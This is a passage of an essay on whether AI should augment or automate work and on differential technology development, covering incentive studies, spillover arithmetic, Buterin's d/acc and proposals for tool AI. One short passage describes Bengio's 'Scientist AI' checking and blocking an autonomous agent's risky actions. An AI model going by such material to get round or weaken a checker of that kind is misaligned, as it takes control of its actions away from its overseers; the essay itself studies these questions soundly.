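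They offer several reasons for the imbalance. Employers want to cut costs quickly, and inventors tend to value efficiency over the social side of work. Research on human-computer interaction also reaches industry less often. AI patents cite 13.4 per cent of papers from its main conferences, compared with 25 per cent in computer vision, though the comparison is a little unfair because computer vision is a branch of AI.

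Another of their reasons is that augmentation is hard to do well. In an experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, an AI tool was at least as accurate as nearly two-thirds of radiologists, but giving radiologists the tool did not improve their diagnoses. They often overrode its confident predictions and relied on its uncertain ones. If aids often fail this way, inventors have a good reason to prefer automation even when nothing distorts their incentives.

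### The case that incentives favour automation

Brynjolfsson also argued in *The Turing Trap* that technologists, managers and policymakers all have too much reason to automate. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) make a similar case in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, blaming the incentives of employers and developers, the way past choices shape later ones, and an ideology among AI researchers whose highest goal is to build machines that surpass people in every respect.

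Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skill more valuable, which is a stricter test than keeping a person involved. Two of the three AI tools they imagine for aircraft mechanics illustrate this. One gives such detailed instructions that "any kid with a screwdriver" can do the repair. The other analyses a trained mechanic's photographs and notes, suggests tests and fills in the paperwork. A person still does the repair with either tool, but the first makes the mechanic's training worthless. Its user would be left doing whatever the machine could not yet do, which Licklider complained about in 1960.

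They also argue that collaboration suits modern AI better than autonomy does. An automatic surgeon has to be nearly perfect, but a stethoscope can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong, because the doctor supplies the judgement. This argument is reasonable for unreliable machines but weakens as they improve. In the experiments on people working with AI, teams tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person.

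Their nine policy directions would affect different parts of the decision to invent, which the harvester example helps to separate.

| Policy direction | What it could change |
|---|---|
| Shape AI for workers in health care and education | What large customers ask for |
| Build AI expertise in government | How well officials can judge a tool |
| Give grants for worthwhile AI | The developer's costs |
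| Foster competition for excellence | The reward for a good design |
| Rebalance the tax treatment of investment | The cost of a machine compared with a worker |
| Increase competition between companies | Who decides what to develop |
| Give workers a voice | What employers buy and how they use it |
| Discourage the taking of workers' expertise | The price of the knowledge used to train AI |
| Loosen occupational licensing | Who may do the work with a new tool's help |

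The evidence most directly supports the tax proposal, because San's study and the work on ageing both found that inventors respond to the supply of labour. The response to a tax may be smaller, however. Lettuce growers lost the people who did more than half of their seasonal work, and few tax reforms would change an employer's costs by nearly as much.

Some evidence also suggests that governments can deliberately steer invention by creating demand. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite a study by Amy Finkelstein, who found that policies to increase vaccination led companies to start more clinical trials of new vaccines. The US Air Force had a similar effect on machine tools, although Noble believed that managers' desire for control mattered too. Health care and education are promising places to try this with AI because governments pay for so much of both.

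None of this evidence proves that the present incentives are wrong. If rising wages lead somebody to invent a harvester, the market may be working as it should. Patent counts alone cannot show that there is too much automation. For that, Acemoglu and colleagues need evidence of costs that inventors and employers ignore, such as the lost value of a mechanic's training.

### One person's automation, another's tool

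The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb object that automating one person's task can augment another person. Satellite navigation automated the route-finding that London taxi drivers spend years learning. This devalued their skill, but it also let many people who had never learned the streets earn a living by driving. A policy that discouraged satellite navigation because it automated a task would have protected the taxi drivers at the expense of these other drivers.

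Many of the patents collected by Autor and colleagues count as augmenting one occupation while automating the work of another. A system for connecting health-care offices electronically, for example, counts as augmenting computer scientists and automating the work of health-record technicians. One for storing confidential information also counts as augmenting computer scientists, but automates the work of billing clerks. Desktop publishing likewise helped journalists at the expense of graphic workers.

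Acemoglu and colleagues allow for this with a category they call expertise-levelling, which they do not consider clearly good for workers. The two sides therefore agree on much of what happens but differ over whose gains should count. Newcomers who can now do skilled work gain, while experts whose skills have become common lose. Economists can measure both effects, but the measurements do not settle how to weigh one against the other.

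The objection weakens the case for some policies more than for others. An official awarding grants has to decide in advance whether a particular invention will augment or automate, and for whom. Autor and colleagues did not have to do this, because they averaged over dozens or even thousands of patents for most occupations, long after the event. A change in payroll tax requires no such judgement, because it works by altering the cost of hiring.

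Gans has also criticised the 2026 proposals directly. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), a post from an American think tank that generally favours free markets, endorses the criticism and argues that millions of business decisions, more than any plan made in Washington, determine what a technology does to jobs. The end of the Bracero programme partly supports this argument, because a decision in Washington did change what people invented within a few years, but hardly in the way its supporters had wanted.

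### Why wages may steer AI less than harvesters

Good evidence shows that the mix of inventions responds to incentives, but it does not show that anyone changed what the most advanced AI systems can do by deliberately choosing augmentation. Shortages of farm and factory workers encouraged automation, but nobody created those shortages to steer technology. The vaccine policies were deliberate, but they concerned medicine. All of these studies also measured how many inventions of a given kind appeared or how widely people used them, not whether a capability would otherwise have been missing.

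General-purpose AI may respond less to such incentives than farm machinery does. A tomato harvester has one market, so the wages of tomato pickers largely determine whether it is profitable. A large language model can be used in hundreds of occupations. If translators did 1 per cent of the work it could take over, a 10 per cent rise in their pay would increase the total possible saving by only about 0.1 per cent, too little to make a laboratory start or abandon a model. The same rise might well determine whether a company adapts an existing model into a product for translators, and taxes, grants and public purchases seem most likely to make a difference at this later stage.

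AI could also weaken the incentive to automate. San points out that if machines replace many workers, those workers become available for other jobs and wages fall, which makes the next labour-saving invention less profitable. In the tomato example, if the wage drops back to $1.40, no one invents the harvester. This effect would be weakest where AI is already far cheaper than a person, because wages would have to fall very far before anyone hired people instead.

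A government that wanted better evidence could copy the structure of San's study. It could choose some medical specialities at random, promise to buy tools that make their staff more accurate than either the staff or the software alone, and compare what suppliers develop for those specialities and for the rest. Choosing hospitals at random would work less well, because suppliers would sell the same tools to all of them. The experiment would mostly test whether the promise changed the products built on general AI models, because the laboratories that train those models have too many other customers for one buyer's promise to affect them visibly.

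## What the history implies for choosing which technologies come first

Wages and demand have often changed what people invent, but seldom because anyone wanted safer technology. Supporters of differential technology development want to influence invention deliberately, by speeding up protective technologies and holding back dangerous ones. Since 2023 several of them have proposed speeding up augmentation and holding back autonomous AI.

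### From bans to timing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), a paper on threats to humanity's survival. He doubted that governments could stop a feasible technology with a large market, because there are many independent countries and none can watch everything. A single breach of a ban on machines that copy themselves in the wild could be fatal. But governments can affect how fast each technology develops, and so perhaps the order in which they arrive. In biotechnology, governments could fund vaccines, sensors and protective gear while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

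Twenty years later, *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned this into advice for research funders and regulators. The paper later appeared in a journal as *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2024). Sandberg, one of its co-authors, also wrote a chapter, *Differential Technology Development*, that sorts protective technologies by how they reduce a risk. The last column below applies his categories to aids for human thought.

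| Type | How it reduces the risk | Sandberg's example | What an aid to thought would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Modifies the dangerous technology | Locks that keep a nuclear weapon from working without a code | Help people inspect an autonomous system's plans and stop the bad ones |
| Defensive | Limits the harm without modifying the technology | Seat belts and airbags | Help people find weak points, such as software flaws, before attackers do |
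| Substitute | Provides the same benefits with less risk | Clean energy in place of fossil fuels | Satisfy customers who would otherwise buy an autonomous agent |

(Sandberg adds that the American military may have set the codes on its nuclear locks to a row of zeros.)

Most proposals to favour augmentation treat it as a substitute for autonomous machines, so the most relevant precedent is solar power, a substitute for fossil fuels. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20 per cent each time the total number shipped has doubled. At that rate, ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase, reduce the price to about 11 per cent of its starting level. Governments and customers who bought panels when they were expensive therefore helped to make them cheap for everyone else.

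Sandbrink and colleagues say that choosing which technologies come first requires foreseeing what a technology will do and influencing when it arrives, and they find both "sometimes viable". Foresight can fail badly. In the 1960s Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, because they saw no military use for it. American engineers translated his book and used it to design stealth bombers.

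People also disagree about which technologies are protective. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) gives the example of a missile shield, which looks defensive but could make its owner more willing to strike first. Nielsen has also heard well-informed people disagree about brain-computer interfaces, which connect a person's nervous system directly to a machine. Some call them obviously protective, because they might help people keep up with AI, and others call them obviously dangerous, because a company or government might use them to control people.

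In his 2002 paper, Bostrom recommended developing superintelligence early because it could help defend against other dangers, such as destructive nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now count that as differential technology development, and wonders whether lists of technologies to develop first mostly reflect whatever people are worrying about at the time. That possibility is a reason to review such lists often, and to be wary of funding a broad technology for decades because it seems protective today.

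### How augmentation became the technology to favour

Bostrom also put "intelligence augmentation" on his 2002 list, beside information technology and surveillance, because it could make people wiser about every other risk. He conceded in a note that it would also help evil people pursue their ambitions. He recommended both augmentation and early superintelligence.

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) in reply to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen that called for faster technological progress in general (Fortune, 2023). Buterin agreed that delay was harmful but thought the direction of progress mattered too. He called his alternative "d/acc", in which "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential and "acc" stands for acceleration.

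Buterin came to favor augmentation after rejecting two other plans for superintelligent AI. The first was to let a single international body build it. He had polled his social media followers about several possible monopolists, and in all nine polls most respondents preferred a ten-year delay for everyone over a monopoly. The second was to encourage many competing AIs so that none could dominate. He thought this balance would be unstable because the strongest AI might improve itself and pull ahead.

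He preferred tools that improve human thinking. Most image generators produced a picture from one instruction, whereas an AI version of Photoshop could let an artist and the software revise a picture together. He argued that frequent human feedback gives people less reason to hand high-level planning to the machine. Such tools would also give developers something profitable to build, while the AI safety movement mostly told them to stop.

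Buterin did not think such tools would be enough for long. He expected someone to eventually build an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person, and wrote that no group of people "using tools with their hands" could compete with it. He thought brain-computer interfaces would have to follow, and later perhaps a merger of people and machines. Licklider had also seen ordinary augmentation as temporary in 1960, but he expected machines to take over afterward, whereas Buterin hoped people would become part of them.

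Critics replied that there might be only a few years left, too few for good technologies to win by moving faster. In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin called this the most compelling argument against his first essay and proposed two ways to slow the dangerous side. The milder one is legal liability, especially for people who use AI. He argued that users who must pay for damage will want systems that respond to their intentions, or "mecha suits for the human mind", and that developers will build what their customers want. If liability proved too weak, he favoured having the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI computers could contain a chip that stops them unless three international bodies sign a new permission every week.

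*Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, a May 2026 conversation with Buterin, Dew and Pande, favors the term "sanctuary technology" for systems that offer safety without taking away people's freedom to act.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the non-profit Future of Life Institute, reached a similar position in 2025. He argued in *Keep the Future Human* that the danger lies in combining high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence in one system. He wanted governments to limit computing power and impose heavy liability on systems that combine all three, and companies to build "tool AI" that lacks at least one. This category is wider than augmentation. It includes a self-driving car, which does only one job but replaces the driver.

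Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argued in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* that risks grow as users give up more control. They described a scale that runs from a program whose output changes nothing else to one that writes and runs new code on its own. They opposed only the top of the scale, but coding agents were approaching it within months.

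The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. It would keep many theories in mind and weigh each one by how well it fits the data:

P(answer | data) = sum over all theories of P(answer | theory) × P(theory | data)

One use would be to check what an autonomous agent is about to do. Suppose one theory has a 70 per cent probability and implies that the action has a 1 per cent chance of causing harm. A rival theory has a 30 per cent probability and implies a 20 per cent chance. The overall risk is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 20, or 6.7 per cent. A checker with a 5 per cent limit would block the action, even though the risk under the more likely theory is below that limit.

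Scientist AI could help human researchers, but when used to check autonomous agents, it is a safety technology rather than an aid to thought. A company with a reliable checker might also release such agents sooner, even though the checker is meant to restrain them.

### Whether tools can stay tools

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, had questioned the contrast between augmentation and superintelligence in 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he argued that amplifying human intelligence was also a route to superhuman intelligence, and probably an easier one than pure AI. He thought developers were already following it without noticing, since every better way to find and share information raised people's abilities a little above their natural level. He recommended, among other projects, letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, five years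 before Kasparov tried it. This route still worried him, because a few greatly amplified people could become "a rather sinister elite".

Buterin replies that he accepts this outcome but prefers to reach it this way, since people would keep some control during the transition. The history gives this hope little support. Freestyle chess did favour teams of people and computers, as Vinge had suggested, but only until people had almost nothing to add. A closer connection between brain and computer might prevent that, but a fast connection is useful only if the person still has something to contribute.

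The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that AI tools are unlikely to remain tools. His economic argument is that customers will prefer an agent that acts on its own, because a tool that waits for a person's approval is slower and more expensive. His technical argument is that a system will often give better answers if it can choose which data to examine, which calculation to run and when to stop. An agent may therefore be better even for somebody who only wants a question answered.

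Programming has gone largely as Gwern predicted, because letting coding assistants search files and run tests made them more useful and also turned them into agents. Even Thinking Machines has trained its models to work for long periods without help.

Supporters of tool AI can answer the economic half of the argument more easily than the technical half, so the case for lasting tools currently rests more on law and customers than on engineering. They can argue that the economics depend on who pays for mistakes. A hospital that is liable for every wrong diagnosis may choose a slower system that a doctor can check. On the technical side, Bengio and colleagues hope to get much of the benefit from a system that only predicts, but theirs is a research proposal, and agents have had several years of commercial development.

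Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, made a broader objection in *The Future of AI Is Already Written* (2025). Inventors often invent the same thing independently, and civilisations with no contact have developed similar technologies. Mechanize concludes that people discover technologies in an order that depends largely on what each one requires and how useful it is. It argues that autonomous agents will appear because they are worth far more than tools, so the only choice is whether to hasten them or wait for somebody else to do it. This conclusion suits Mechanize's business, which sells training environments to the laboratories building such agents, but it could still be right.

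The worry is older than Mechanize, and *Differential technological development*, an introduction to the subject on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises it at the start. Sandberg also takes it seriously, quoting Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture", which holds that people will eventually obtain every important capability that some technology makes possible, unless research effectively stops. But the conjecture doesn't specify the order in which those capabilities arrive. Sandberg points out that vaccines could have preceded long-range sea voyages, which would have spared the Americas enormous epidemics. He also notes that some ideas, such as signalling towers for long-distance messages, went unused for a long time after people first thought of them. *My techno-optimism* similarly argues that solar panels improved because people spent decades demanding and funding them.

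The cases since 1960 support Mechanize's view that people have little control over which technologies get built, but they also support its critics' view that people can affect when. Telefunken had a mouse three or four years after Engelbart's laboratory, and no capability in this history clearly depended on a single programme. But about thirty years passed between General Electric's abandoned record-playback project and a successful control that machinists could program themselves. That gap may be trivial in the long run of technology, but it is most of a machinist's working life. Mechanize itself accepts that people can hasten automation. This means they can change when technologies arrive, which is all that differential technology development requires.

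### When help for one technology speeds up another

Speeding up a protective technology gains less time if the same work also speeds up the dangerous one. A simple formula measures the loss. Suppose the protective technology would arrive in year F and the dangerous one in year D, so the lead is D − F. Extra funding brings the first forward by x years and the second by s times x, where s is the size of the spillover. The new lead is

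(D − sx) − (F − x) = (D − F) + x(1 − s)

The funding therefore lengthens the lead by x(1 − s) years. In the illustration below, the protective technology would arrive in year 6 and the dangerous one in year 10 without funding. Funding brings the protective one forward four years, to year 2. The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured s for any technology in this history.

| Spillover s | Dangerous technology arrives | Lead | Change in the lead |
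|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Year 9 | 7 years | +3 |
| 0.75 | Year 7 | 5 years | +1 |
| 1.25 | Year 5 | 3 years | −1 |

When s is 1, the lead does not change. Bostrom described this case in 2002, when he called work that advances attack and defence equally "neutral" for security. Nielsen replies to Bostrom's case for early superintelligence that s might exceed 1, because superintelligence could help attackers more than defenders.

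The date when the dangerous technology arrives also matters, and in every row the funding brings it forward. If s is 0.75, the lead grows by one year, but courts, regulators and schools have three fewer years to prepare. They may not be able to make up for that with the extra year of lead, since tools such as better word processors do little to speed up passing a law.

Spillover also changes which project a funder should choose. A smaller project that brings a protective technology forward by 18 months, with a spillover of 0.1, adds 1.35 years to the lead. That is more than the four-year project adds with a spillover of 0.75, and the smaller project brings the dangerous technology forward by less than two months instead of three years.

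Delaying the dangerous technology by d years changes the gain to x(1 − s) + d. With the worst spillover in the table, a delay of one year would be enough to restore the original lead. Buterin's move from pure acceleration in 2023 to liability and a possible pause in 2025 makes sense by this formula. If spillover is high, even generous funding for good technologies adds little to the lead, and most of it has to come from delay.

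### How large the spillovers have been

The web shows how work meant for people can become essential to machines. In 2019 OpenAI trained its language model GPT-2 on about eight million web pages. To find pages worth reading, it used links on the discussion site Reddit that had earned at least three points from other users. People had written and recommended these pages for each other, and OpenAI used both the writing and the recommendations to train its model.

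It would be easy to conclude that the web's spillover was enormous, but s measures years, not dependence. A technology that needs several ingredients cannot arrive until it has the last of them:

D = the latest of the dates when text, computing power and methods are ready

Suppose a language model needs enough online text, which exists by year 20, the right methods, which exist by year 27, and cheap chips, which exist by year 28. The model's arrival date, D, is then year 28. Bringing the web forward by four years would not change D, so the spillover is zero, even though the model could not exist without the web. Spending the same money to make the chips cheap four years sooner would have moved D only to year 27, because the methods would not have been ready before then.

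The real dates fit this pattern fairly well. The web held a huge amount of text in the 2000s, but the transformer appeared only in 2017, and chips fast enough to train large models on that text became affordable at about the same time. If the web had arrived a decade earlier, language models would probably have arrived much less than a decade earlier. Cheap computing is a likelier source of large spillovers, since graphics chips, funded by the video game market, eased a shortage of computing power that had held back neural networks for years.

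The case of computer networks resembles that of the web. The ARPANET let people share distant computers and exchange mail, and later networks carried the data that autonomous systems needed. But in the 1970s, planning and vision programs were limited more by slow processors and incomplete descriptions of the world than by a lack of connections between them. The ARPANET's spillover to autonomous AI was probably small at first and much larger decades later, so s depends on how far ahead a funder looks.

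Text was one of the bottlenecks in machine translation, so the bilingual records that people kept for their own purposes helped statistical systems arrive sooner. Coding assistants probably do even more to advance coding agents, because both can run on the same language model, and a better model for an assistant usually makes a better agent too. The comparison with solar power fails here, since cheaper solar panels don't make coal plants burn any better.

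Some work on augmentation has hardly helped autonomous machines. The Scandinavian researchers' cardboard printers showed how graphic workers wanted to arrange a page, and Engelbart's five-key keyset suited a person's left hand, but neither was useful in a planning program. TCO's labels reduced emissions from screens, which benefits only the people sitting in front of them. Spillover seems lowest for work on the person's side, such as training, working methods and the design of controls, and highest for memory, processors and general models. A funder who wanted to favour augmentation without speeding up autonomous AI would therefore fund work on the person's side. Engelbart also thought most of the gain would come from such work, though ARC's difficulties in spreading its methods suggest that this gain is hard to achieve.

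Research on autonomous AI has also helped produce tools for people. Funding for it in the 1960s and 1970s produced the A* search method that drivers now use, and speech research that led to dictation programs. Cutting that funding would therefore have delayed some aids for people. The same formula applies. If delaying autonomous AI by d years also delays the protective technology by r times d, the lead grows by only d(1 − r). In the 1960s, when both groups at SRI used the same computers and people moved between the groups, r may have been as large as s.

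### When steering could work

A lead is useful only while people can do something with it. For augmentation, that period begins when ordinary users have the aid, not when a laboratory demonstrates it. It ends when somebody releases a dangerous autonomous system, or when people stop improving on what a machine does alone, whichever comes first. If F is now the date of ordinary use, D the first release by anyone, and H the date when people stop adding anything, then

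useful time = the earlier of D and H, minus F

Suppose people start using an aid in year 2 and would stop contributing anything useful in year 8. A cautious company would release an autonomous system in year 10, but its rival would release one in year 6. The aid is then useful for four years, from year 2 to year 6. Persuading the cautious company to wait longer would not extend that period, because the rival releases first. Persuading the rival to wait until year 10 would add only two years, because the human contribution ends in year 8. A customer who brings the aid into ordinary use a year earlier would add a full year, as long as the purchase does not also speed up the rival. Steering therefore requires a buyer for the aid, a lasting human contribution, purchases that do little to speed up autonomous systems, and rivals who also hold back.

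Numerical control had a committed buyer, the US Air Force, but TIPS, the Swedish newspaper system, never found one. Funders of protective technology have so far tended to support inventors rather than secure buyers. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, advertised a "defensive acceleration" programme that covered founders' living expenses for 12 weeks and gave the organiser an option to invest $250,000 in each company. Such support can produce a prototype, but the start-up then has to find customers. Liability might create some by making companies want tools they can control. Public hospitals and schools could also be customers.

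How long people go on contributing depends on the task. In freestyle chess they contributed for 10 to 20 years, but professional forecasters lost most of their lead over machines in about a year, and an aid can take longer than that to develop and sell. People may contribute for longer in work where success is slow to measure or disputed, because it is harder to train a machine for such work. Laws that require a human decision can keep people responsible for a result after they have stopped improving it.

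Low spillover is partly a matter of choosing the right project, but rivals are largely outside a funder's control. Sandberg explains the problem with what he calls the unilateralist's curse. If each of several groups judges independently whether to release something harmful, the most mistaken group decides for everyone. With n groups, each with a probability p of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does so is

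1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 5 per cent, the chance is 40 per cent with ten groups and 92 per cent with fifty. Sharing information lowers the risk because the groups' mistakes are then more likely to be corrected.

The same arithmetic helps protective technology, which needs only one willing funder. If ten funders each have a 20 per cent chance of supporting a good project, the chance that at least one will is 89 per cent. Engelbart's laboratory survived this way in the 1960s, when Taylor at NASA provided money that Licklider would not. But a single funder cannot make everyone use the protective technology instead of the dangerous one.

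One country's restraint may also achieve little. Other governments kept funding automatic translation after the ALPAC report of 1966, and they failed to get far ahead of the United States only because the technology was not ready. When a technology works, a country that holds back is likely to end up buying it from abroad, as many countries do with industrial robots. *d/acc* argues more bluntly that whoever cheats most on a slowdown gets ahead.

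Some agreements to restrict technologies have still held. In Sandberg's survey, bans tended to work when a technology needed large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people wanted it, or when one body could enforce the rule. Countries agreed in 1995 to ban lasers designed to blind soldiers, before any army had used them in battle, and interest in such weapons has stayed low. Canada banned margarine for most of the years from 1886 to 1949, but people could make it cheaply and wanted to eat it. The largest AI models meet only the first condition. Training them takes enormous computing centres, but companies and governments want them badly, and no single body yet governs them all.

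Sandberg found no ban that was completely effective. Nielsen answers that people still find a front-door lock worth having, even though it does not stop a determined burglar. For example, the United States has restricted what China can buy from ASML, a Dutch company with a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. Nielsen thinks a rival might need more than a decade to catch up with ASML. That delay would exceed most of the leads that augmentation programmes gained in this history. But restricting computing power would also slow the augmentation tools that run on the same chips.

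Of the earlier cases, TCO's screen labels come closest to meeting all four conditions. Employers wanted the label, a screen is useful only if someone looks at it, lower emissions did not advance autonomous machines, and rival manufacturers gained more by joining than by staying out. But the labels affected only how safe and comfortable screens were and did not change what people could do with a computer. AI for medical staff might meet the first two conditions for some years, since governments buy much of it and can insist that it help doctors rather than replace them. It would probably fail the third if it ran on the same general models as autonomous agents, and the fourth would depend on AI laboratories that have many other customers.
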